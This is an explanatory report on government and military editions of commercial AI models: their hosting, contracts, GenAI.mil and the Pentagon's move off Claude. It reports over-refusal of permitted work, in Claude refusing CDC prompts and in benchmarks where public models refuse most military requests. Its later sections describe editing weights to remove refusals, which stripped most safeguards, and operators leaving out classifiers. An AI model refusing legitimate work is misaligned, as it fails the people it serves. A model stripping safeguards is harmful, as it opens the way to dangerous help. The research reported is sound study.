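# Government and Defense Editions of Commercial Frontier AI Models

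## What a government edition is and how it differs from the public model

A government edition is a version of a commercial AI model that its developer offers to public agencies with its own hosting, behavior, safeguards or terms. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time. In 2025 the US Defense Department's AI office made agreements with four American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). By September 2026 the department was running commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels varied between the two. Saying that "the military uses ChatGPT" can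 therefore describe several different products.

### The public version and its safeguards

Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all run on large language models. A developer trains such a model on an enormous body of text, which produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. It composes each answer by sampling from a range of probable continuations, so the same prompt may produce different replies. Its refusals come from a learned tendency rather than a list of forbidden topics, and it can mistakenly refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

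Ordinary users have no access to a model's weights. They type a prompt into a website or app, and computers that the developer owns or rents run the model and return the answer. This arrangement is called software as a service. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), which sets rules for military users of cloud services, makes the provider of such a service responsible for the security of the hardware, operating system and application. The customer is responsible for its own data and the settings it controls. Because every prompt passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can look for abuse, cut off a customer or replace the model with a newer one. Much of what is unusual about government editions results from weakening or removing this control.

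The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of the limits on a public model, describing three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude. In the order, issued in August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled largely for Anthropic in its suit over its supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. The legal conclusions remain in contention because the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic in a parallel case a month later, as Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) note in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The description of Claude's protections is less open to dispute, since it comes mostly from Anthropic's own evidence and the judge listed it among the facts that neither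 side disputed.

The innermost layer is training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which is called alignment, and the model's refusals come largely from this training. Some are false refusals, in which the model declines a legitimate request. This behavior is stored in the weights, so a copy on a ship or in a sealed data center declines the same kinds of request as a copy in the developer's building, unless someone retrains it or instructs it differently.

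Safeguards around the model detect, in real time, activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene. The usual tool is a classifier, a separate program that scores prompts or answers for prohibited content and may log, flag or block them. Because a classifier is not part of the model's weights, whoever operates the system can leave it out, change its thresholds or send its alerts to somebody else. OpenAI uses the term "safety stack" for all the technical safeguards around a deployed model, including trained refusals and classifiers.

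The outermost layer is the usage policy, the developer's written rules on what customers may use the model for, which bind them through the contract. Anthropic's public policy prohibits, among other things, exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, designing weapons and watching people without their consent. A policy cannot block a prohibited use by itself, but a developer that learns of a breach has grounds to object or end the contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit" on Claude's military work, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

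In the public version, a single bad request can trigger three layers of control: the model declines it, a classifier flags it, and the policy allows the developer to close the account. Government editions separate these layers.

### Why agencies want something different

Governments need a separate edition partly because a public service sends each prompt over the internet to a company's computers. Officials may not send classified information there, however good the company's security is.

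The other reason is that lawful government work often resembles the misuse that developers train their models to refuse. Intelligence analysts have to summarize documents marked as classified, and military planners have to ask about attacks. Anthropic gives the handling of classified documents, military operations and threat analysis as examples of requests that the civilian rules would prohibit. Civilian agencies also run into this problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. This was probably because questions about dangerous pathogens are routine at a disease agency but alarming almost anywhere else, though the judge's summary of the court record does not describe the prompts. Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable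 for the agency's mission. The judge saw no sign in the record that the agency considered the limits malicious or even negligent.

Moving a model onto a secure network protects the data, and retraining it can reduce refusals, but neither measure does both.

### Networks, clearances and the companies in between

The Defense Department separates its networks by the sensitivity of the information they carry. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, and SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, the middle of the three classification grades (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret). The department rates cloud services by Impact Level, which combines the type of information with the harm that its loss, corruption or unavailability would do. The numbering has gaps because the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) merged levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases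 new cloud security requirement guide*. DISA's guide defines the remaining four levels as follows.

| Impact Level | Information | How the service connects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information outside the controlled category | Through the cloud provider's own internet connection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | Through the department's monitored access points |
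| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | Through the department's monitored access points |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Only in government clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks |

Top Secret systems fall outside the scale and follow other rules. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude for work at levels 4 and 5. Such an authorization concerns how well the surrounding service protects data, not what the model will answer, so a model at level 5 may refuse as many requests as the one on the public website.

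Classified networks are commonly air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or to the developer's own systems. To move data across an air gap, someone copies it to a removable device and carries it over, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes. Because prompts cannot leave the network, the model's weights must be installed inside it. Any record a classifier makes also stays inside unless the government chooses to release it.

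People also need a security clearance, which is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. A company needs its own facility clearance before it can take on classified work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting by the department's counterintelligence and security agency. If a model failed on a secret document, its developer could not look at that document without cleared staff.

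Two other kinds of company usually stand between the developer and the user. Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft supply the data centers. Each host applies to DISA for a provisional authorization. AWS describes its own as a reusable certification that shortens the checks each military customer must make. At level 4 and above, the host's administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other "US persons". At every level, the department's systems must be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the department controls, partly to protect the data from the host's own employees.

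An integrator is a contractor that builds the model into the software that military users work with. The best-known example is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System has run on models from more than one developer. Maven's users work in Palantir's program and may give little thought to whose model it runs on. The developer's role can be small. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model, either to the department or to a main contractor. The platform partners were also the ones that agreed to Anthropic's military usage policy, so a developer's rules can apply to a soldier through an integrator's contract.

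### Four things that can change

A government edition can differ from the public model in its hosting, meaning whose computers run it and on what network. The model can also behave differently because of tendencies trained into its weights. The filters can differ in which classifiers run, whether they can block anything, and who reads what they record. The terms can differ in what the customer agrees not to do.

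ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, differs from ChatGPT Enterprise mainly in how it is hosted. GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency with ChatGPT Gov* described it as a container of code that agencies license and run in their own space on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whereas OpenAI itself runs the otherwise similar ChatGPT Enterprise. The container uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, so "self-hosting" appears to mean that the agency runs the chat application while Microsoft's service runs the model. Agencies got GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, with many of ChatGPT Enterprise's features and under the usual usage policies. Nothing in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) indicates a special model, and OpenAI mentioned no change to refusals or filters. It said the product would let agencies manage their own security and privacy requirements, including Impact Level 5,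 and approve the tool for non-public data sooner.

Claude Gov, which the Defense Department has used since March 2025, differs in all four respects. The department gets it through partner platforms. Anthropic says that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at intelligence documents, certain languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data, but its announcement included no measurements. There is better evidence that Claude Gov has less filtering than the commercial product. It was undisputed in court that a monitoring program records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores. The terms that the department's platform partners accepted had fewer restrictions than the public policy, although they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

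A developer can also change only the contract terms. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Such an exception needs no retraining, but it may achieve little if the model still declines the work that the contract now allows.

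The four can vary separately, but they affect one another, and hosting has the widest effect. If the developer cannot reach the network, it cannot receive a classifier's reports, so someone inside has to read them. Hosting also affects how useful the product is, apart from any refusals. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it there matched four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, had no programming interface and could not work inside an email inbox. The time comparison is one anonymous user's estimate, but the complaint is about how the model is deployed rather than the model itself.

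Public debate tends to call all of this "guardrails". The dispute that led to Anthropic's exclusion was, on its face, about contract terms. The department wanted an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, and Anthropic would not give up its two remaining prohibitions. Signing would not by itself have changed the model's weights.

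## The editions on offer and how they reach military networks

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each began selling a product for the US government between January and August 2025. Their announcements are sales documents that cover features more than safeguards, but they include the dates and some of the networks and hosts.

### What each developer announced

OpenAI came first, with ChatGPT Gov on January 28, 2025. Agencies could install it in Microsoft's commercial Azure cloud or in Azure Government, a separate cloud for government customers. OpenAI was also considering extending it to Azure's classified regions, which are groups of data centers that Microsoft runs as single units. On June 16, OpenAI gathered its public-sector work into a program called OpenAI for Government. OpenAI (2025) listed ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Gov under the program, along with hands-on support, advance information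 about upcoming products, and custom models for national security "on a limited basis". It did not explain how the custom models differed from the public ones or where they would run.

Agencies were already using Claude Gov when Anthropic announced it on June 6, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), only customers working in classified environments had access to it, and the models went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cited a person familiar with the product as saying it could run in Top Secret systems.

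The name "Claude Gov" has since become less precise. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded an August 2025 agreement between Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA) to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government, where most users do no classified work. The Department of Veterans Affairs called the service it suspended in March 2026 "Claude for Government", so there were probably two products with similar names.

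xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its government line on July 14, 2025. xAI (2025) offered its commercial tools, including Grok 4, then its most advanced model. It promised custom models for particular customers, engineers with security clearances, and versions for classified networks "soon". The offer was open "first" to the US government, which leaves room for other buyers. Anthropic, by contrast, described Claude Gov as exclusively for US national security customers.

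Google released Gemini for Government on August 21, 2025, and sold it in partnership with the GSA. *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) presented it as a comprehensive package, while GSA (2025) emphasized the deep discounts. According to Neowin's *Google launches Gemini for Government at near-zero cost for US agencies*, the package included search across an agency's own files, video and image generation, the note-taking tool NotebookLM and ready-made research agents. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task in several steps. The package also had High-level authorization from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which the government approves cloud services.

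The table adds ChatGPT Mil, a later edition for the unclassified platform GenAI.mil.

| Edition | Announced | Network level | Host | Stated differences from the public product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | January 28, 2025 | Unclassified; meant to help agencies meet requirements such as Impact Level 5 | Microsoft Azure, in the agency's own cloud | The agency manages its own security, privacy and compliance |
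| Claude Gov | June 6, 2025 | Classified, reportedly up to Top Secret | Amazon Web Services | Fewer refusals over classified material; better with intelligence documents, some languages and cybersecurity data |
| OpenAI's custom national security models | June 16, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No details |
| Grok for Government | July 14, 2025 | Impact Level 5 from August 2026; classified versions promised | Not stated | Custom models for some customers; live information from the social network X |
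| Gemini for Government | August 21, 2025 | Impact Level 5 on GenAI.mil from December 2025 | Google Cloud | A bundle of search, agents and security features at a discount |
| ChatGPT Mil | February 9, 2026 | Impact Level 5 from August 2026 | A government cloud that OpenAI did not name | Data stays in the government environment and does not train OpenAI's public models |

Of the announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, only Anthropic's mentions refusals. OpenAI and xAI mostly advertised security, support and access, though they may have changed how their models respond without advertising it.

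### From the developer to the user

Claude's route into the military is the best documented, because Anthropic's lawsuit put parts of it on the record. Anthropic first built Claude Gov around feedback from government customers, then supplied a finished model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so to update it, the company has to train a new model and replace the old one.

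A cloud host then installs the weights in a region that the government has accredited for the right level of secrecy. Amazon Web Services hosted Claude Gov. Nextgov/FCW reported that government customers could already get two earlier models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon. Cloud providers and the Defense Department put each new Claude model through security testing and evaluation before the department approves it for operations.

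At this point the model can answer prompts, but it isn't connected to the maps, reports and sensor data that military staff work with. The integrator supplies that connection. By July 2025 Palantir had built Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks", according to Anthropic's announcement of its agreement with the department. The most prominent of these was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, relying on sources cited by The Washington Post, reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, drew on classified data to find and rank targets in the US campaign in Iran.

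The last step is to give people accounts. On Maven, these are accounts for Palantir's program, so changing the model means changing Palantir's software. This became important when the department decided to remove Claude.

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Claude Gov was on classified networks before Claude was authorized in June 2025 for unclassified work at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Evidently, a company does not need approval for less sensitive networks before its models can run on classified ones. The Top Secret facility clearance was separate because it covered the company, not the model.

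GenAI.mil reaches military networks differently because the department runs the platform itself. A defense official told Nextgov/FCW (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that engineers had to build ChatGPT Mil in an environment separate from the commercial model, since sensitive military information cannot go into the public one. A former official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

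Getting an edition onto a military network takes months, even for unclassified work. The ChatGPT Mil effort began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it didn't open until August 31.

### The agreements of July 2025 and May 2026

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office announced its agreements with the four developers on July 14, 2025. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop agentic workflows, in which AI agents do some of the work, for national security missions that the department did not specify. xAI received its award while Grok was under scrutiny for generating racist and antisemitic comments after an update.

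The $200 million attached to each agreement is the most the department can pay under it. Anthropic's was a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. Anthropic planned to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data, which means giving a trained model further training on a smaller, specialized collection. OpenAI had announced a pilot with the same office and the same ceiling in June, so the June and July announcements probably concern one contract. The uses OpenAI named were mostly administrative: health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchasing, and cyber defense.

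None of this gave the department a ready substitute for Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Vincent quotes him as calling this a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Michael said a single supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave troops with a worse tool.

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion in February 2026, according to Scientific American. In May, the Defense Department, which has also called itself the War Department since September 2025, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later the same day, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department said the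 eight companies would deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use".

The department called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", though they do different things. OpenAI and Google develop frontier models, as does SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly as cloud hosts, and NVIDIA as the chipmaker. Anthropic is not on the list, even though its model was the one already in place.

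The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which is the Secret level, and Impact Level 7, which the department's published cloud rules do not define. Breaking Defense (2026) called Level 7 semi-official, and Federal News Network described it as supporting "highly restricted data". It is probably shorthand for systems above Secret.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details, so the announcement did not mean that all eight had products running on secret networks.

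### GenAI.mil

Most military employees are more likely to use these models on GenAI.mil than on a classified system. The War Department launched the platform on December 9, 2025 for its more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini for Government was the only model at first. The department said Gemini could check its answers against Google Search, which would "dramatically" reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. xAI similarly promised military users live information from X in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025). Both features need an outside connection, so neither could work the same way on an air-gapped network.

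Officials had expected Claude, ChatGPT and Grok to follow soon. The dispute over contract terms ended the plan for Claude, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The War Department had aimed to add Grok in early 2026, but it arrived on August 31, the same day as ChatGPT Mil.

The Department of War listed planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT Mil, and said it would start with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task). Grok for Government lets users choose between faster and more deliberate reasoning, and has "playbooks" that store a unit's methods for reuse. The department suggested it for market research and supply chains, and credited it to "Starshield AI" rather than xAI.

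OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes safeguards in the model and the platform "supporting all lawful uses". This wording is looser than in June 2025, when OpenAI said every use in its Pentagon pilot had to comply with its usage policies.

Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a connection and a great deal of computing power. The department is testing other tools for combat, so this limit applies to GenAI.mil, not to military AI in general.

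The platform's user count is large but is a poor measure of how much people rely on it, since a unique user may have logged in only once. The platform passed one million unique users in its first two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had over 1.3 million after five months and 1.7 million after nine, so new users fell from about 500,000 a month to about 100,000. In May the War Department reported "tens of millions of prompts" over five months, or between 15 and 75 per person. Some people no doubt used it every day, but the typical user cannot have used it very heavily. The department also said that the platform was cutting many tasks "from months to days", but gave no measurements.

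The officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September disagreed about how far the tools had come. One used them for "anything I can" and had told staff not to bring in work they hadn't run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. Another, the official who worked faster with Claude at home, warned against overselling the department's progress and complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil.

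That complaint is hard to reconcile with the department's claim four months earlier that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" there. The department and the official may mean different things by "agent." Marketers often call an assistant with saved instructions an agent, whereas the official was talking about tools that connect to other software. Now that several models are available, people have also begun to choose between them. One defense official, who preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing, told Nextgov/FCW that the department wanted to give people that choice.

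### Moving classified systems off Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. Many civilian agencies stopped within days. According to the record before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks.

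The Defense Department had a harder job. On March 5 its chief information officer told all its components to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network within 180 days, by September 1. Removing a model from software that sorts intelligence is harder than blocking a chatbot that staff reach through a browser, because the agency has to put in another model and check that the software still works. The department was also at war, and Capital Brief reported that Claude remained part of the campaign in Iran after the order. During the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with a handover if the department wanted another supplier.

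The department missed its deadline. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. The work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". Michael did not explain whether the percentage referred to systems, users or the volume of work. If Maven was already finished, the remaining 10% involved other systems, which he did not name.

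The courts did not interrupt the move. Even the California ruling left the department free to choose its own supplier, and on September 25 the Washington appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's republished story, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The original target was the end of August, so the delay may have been about five weeks. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, put it at about two months and attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude. It also noted growing military use of OpenAI's tools.

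Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, then said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, noted that Sankar spoke as a military contractor whose platform had contained Claude. Sankar was well placed to know, but Palantir also has a commercial interest in a smooth transition.

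Michael went further and said the replacements were better. He told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and he offered no test results. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the department had little reason to install newer versions of Claude after ordering its removal, so users may have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an older Claude.

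One possible exception is Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company offered for defensive cybersecurity work in April 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos that month, after the order to remove Anthropic's products. 정 says the October halt covered Anthropic's products in general but does not mention Mythos, so it is unclear whether the NSA stopped using it too.

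## How the models are changed to refuse less

A model moved onto a secret network still refuses the same requests, so a government that wants fewer refusals needs a retrained model or different standing instructions. Anthropic advertises that Claude Gov refuses less, and OpenAI says the Defense Department asked it for fewer refusals too.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train a language model in stages. It first learns to continue text of every kind, including text about bombs and poisons, and at that point it has no settled tendency to refuse requests. Refusals come mostly from a later stage, post-training, which shapes how the model responds to people. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically use one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on sample requests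 paired with the replies the developer wants, some of which are refusals. In preference tuning, the developer rewards the replies that graders prefer, so the model gives more replies like them.

No set of examples covers every request, so the model has to generalize, and it can only use what is in the text, such as the subject, the vocabulary and the requested output. A question about how insurgents hide explosives beside a road resembles the dangerous examples regardless of who sends it.

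The model cannot verify who the user is. An impostor could type "I am an Army intelligence officer" as easily as a real officer could. On a classified network, guards and log-ins have already established that the user holds a clearance, but the model doesn't have that information unless the operator includes it in the standing instructions. Even then, the model cannot tell whether the user has the authority for a particular task. A public model that declines a lawful military request is therefore often behaving as its developer intended toward strangers.

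### Two kinds of error

The opposite of a false refusal is wrongful compliance, in which the model carries out a request that the law, the contract or the developer's rules prohibit.

Suppose 100 people send a model the same question about roadside bombs, and five of them intend to plant one. Refusing fails the 95 people with good reasons for asking, while answering helps the five bombers. The model cannot distinguish the two groups from the question alone, so training it to answer more often reduces unnecessary refusals but increases harmful answers. When legitimate and harmful requests are worded differently, better training can reduce both errors. For instance, a model can learn to distinguish a request to summarize a report about an attack from a request to help plan one.

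The balance depends on who the users are. If all 100 people are cleared analysts, answering does little harm, which is the main argument for a military model that refuses less. But a closed network does not remove the second error, because some uses remain prohibited there. OpenAI told reporters that its tools still refuse uses that cross its announced limits, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The limits cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These uses would often be hard for a model to recognize from a prompt. For example, a request to match phone numbers against location records reads the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans.

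The best-documented false refusals at a government agency were by the commercial Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency. Government lawyers repeatedly cited these refusals in their briefs against Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California based its account on declarations by Emil Michael and an email from his negotiations with Anthropic. The email, evidently from Anthropic's side, described the problem as "now almost resolved". Anthropic's evidence was that, once it learned of the refusals, it acted promptly with its partners so that the CDC could use Claude in a way that suited the agency's "mission and expertise".

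That description leaves out how the problem was fixed. Anthropic and its partners may have changed the model's instructions, relaxed a classifier or moved the agency to another version. The phrase "enable use of the model" suggests that the CDC kept the model it had, in which case nobody needed to retrain it. The judge also didn't say how many prompts were refused. Nothing in the record indicated that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome, so the case is weak evidence that Anthropic was obstructing an agency. It is stronger evidence that a product tuned for the public can fail a specialist user, and that the developer can fix this without rewriting the contract.

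### How often public models refuse military requests

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much. They asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write 221 prompts without help from AI. The prompts had to be realistic, common in military work and likely to provoke a refusal. The team then tested 31 public models on these prompts.

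A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second model judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission of ignorance. Blank replies formed a separate category. The table gives the results for models from the four developers with Pentagon agreements, as well as for the models that answered the most and those that refused the most.

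| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.4% | 56.9% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
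| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's models refused far more than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic had the stricter contract terms. GPT-5.2 answered about one prompt in 24, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered nearly half. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before replying. Claude's blank replies probably came from filters running beside the model. FitzGerald and colleagues expect that these filters would be easier to remove for a military customer than a trained refusal.

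Military training alone did not reduce refusals. EdgeRunner had already tuned gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, for military work, but the tuned version and the original both answered 3.0% of the veterans' prompts. A developer that fine-tunes on the department's data may therefore still have to deal with refusals separately.

The percentages depend on the choice of prompts. The researchers also had three models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the 1,500 that scored best. GPT-5.2 answered 15.9% of these, and DeepSeek R1 answered 86.7%. The models' results on the two sets correlated above 0.9, so the ranking of the models depends less on the prompts than the percentages do. A third set of 1,047 prompts, all written by a model, was less realistic. One question was about the weaknesses of a carrier's electronic warfare equipment but didn't name the carrier,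 so no model could have answered it properly.

Another weakness is that the scoring would count a refusal as an answer if it contained none of the listed phrases. Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but the team left a direct comparison with human judgments for later.

A test with a different design produced almost no refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and people checked them. One question is when an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians may go ahead. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attackers must take feasible precautions. The highest refusal rate among the 21 models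 tested was 1.7%, or about nine questions.

GPT-5 Mini answered about 94% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but refused about 95% of the veterans' prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused the veterans' prompts least often, yet its few refusals in the multiple-choice test were spread over nine of the 12 subject categories.

Neither figure measures how often a model refuses on an ordinary working day. Johns and colleagues removed violent content from their questions so that stray keywords would not trigger a refusal, and their multiple-choice format required the model to recognize a rule, not to help with an operation. The veterans looked for requests that would cause trouble. If one prompt in 50 were like the veterans', a model that refused 95% of those and nothing else would refuse about 2% of the day's prompts.

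Some words seemed to trigger refusals even in the milder test. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when troops may fire. Johns and colleagues suspected that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" were the cause, but did not reword the questions to check. Qwen 3 Next 80B, a Chinese model, refused questions on the law of neutrality, possibly because they touched on borders and sovereignty. Such refusals are rare, but the researchers note that these tend to involve serious matters like the use of force and the treatment of detainees.

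Both teams tested public models, not government editions, and treated every refusal as a mistake. Neither test set includes requests that a military model ought to decline, such as help with an unlawful order, so the results measure only false refusals, and a model that answered everything would get a perfect refusal score. Newer models have replaced most of those tested.

### What else changes when refusals fall

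Making a model refuse less can worsen its performance on ordinary tasks, and can also make it more likely to help with harmful requests unrelated to the military.

FitzGerald and colleagues measured the first kind on EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter model. They altered its weights without retraining it, producing a series of versions that refused less and less. They tested these versions on military subjects such as combat medicine, logistics and ground maintenance, and on general science, mathematics and instruction-following. The table gives each change in test score as a percentage of the original model's score, so a fall of 14.3% would take a score of 80 to about 69.

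| Refusals of non-military harmful prompts | Veterans' prompts answered | Change in military test scores | Change in general test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given (original model) | 3.0% | – | – |
| 87% | 29.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| 57% | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 40% | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 4% | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Raising the answer rate from 3% to nearly 70% lowered performance on military tasks by an average of about 2%. Removing most of the remaining refusals caused much larger losses, and the most heavily altered version answered fewer of the veterans' prompts than milder versions did.

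The losses also varied between tests, which the averages don't show. In the version that answered 69.5% of the prompts, the score on a test of common misconceptions fell by 13%, while the score on grade-school mathematics barely changed. The researchers read through the new mistakes and found no pattern. The models reasoned at the same length as before but were wrong more often.

The first column bears on the second kind of damage. The version that answered 93% of the military prompts refused only 10% of the general harmful ones, so it had lost nearly all of its safeguards on subjects unrelated to defense. But the researchers had tuned their alterations on those general prompts, so their experiment shows that making a model refuse less on non-military subjects also made it refuse less on military ones. It does not prove that training a model for military work weakens its refusals on other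 subjects.

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusals in language models depend largely on a single internal feature, and the EdgeRunner team built on that work. If that feature governs refusals across many subjects, a developer that weakens it for one subject may weaken it for the rest. But training gives a developer finer control than editing the feature directly. With enough examples of when to answer and when to refuse, a model could in principle learn to discuss explosives with soldiers while still refusing to help someone harass an ex-partner.

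FitzGerald and colleagues recommend removing only the refusals that obstruct a mission and keeping other protections, such as those against impersonation and leaking personal information. They also argue that only a model built for the military from the start, with no training to refuse military requests, can reach both full accuracy and no refusals. EdgeRunner sells military models, and the paper includes no model that meets this standard. Their work therefore hasn't tested whether a model can refuse fewer military requests while keeping its other protections intact.

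### What the developers have disclosed

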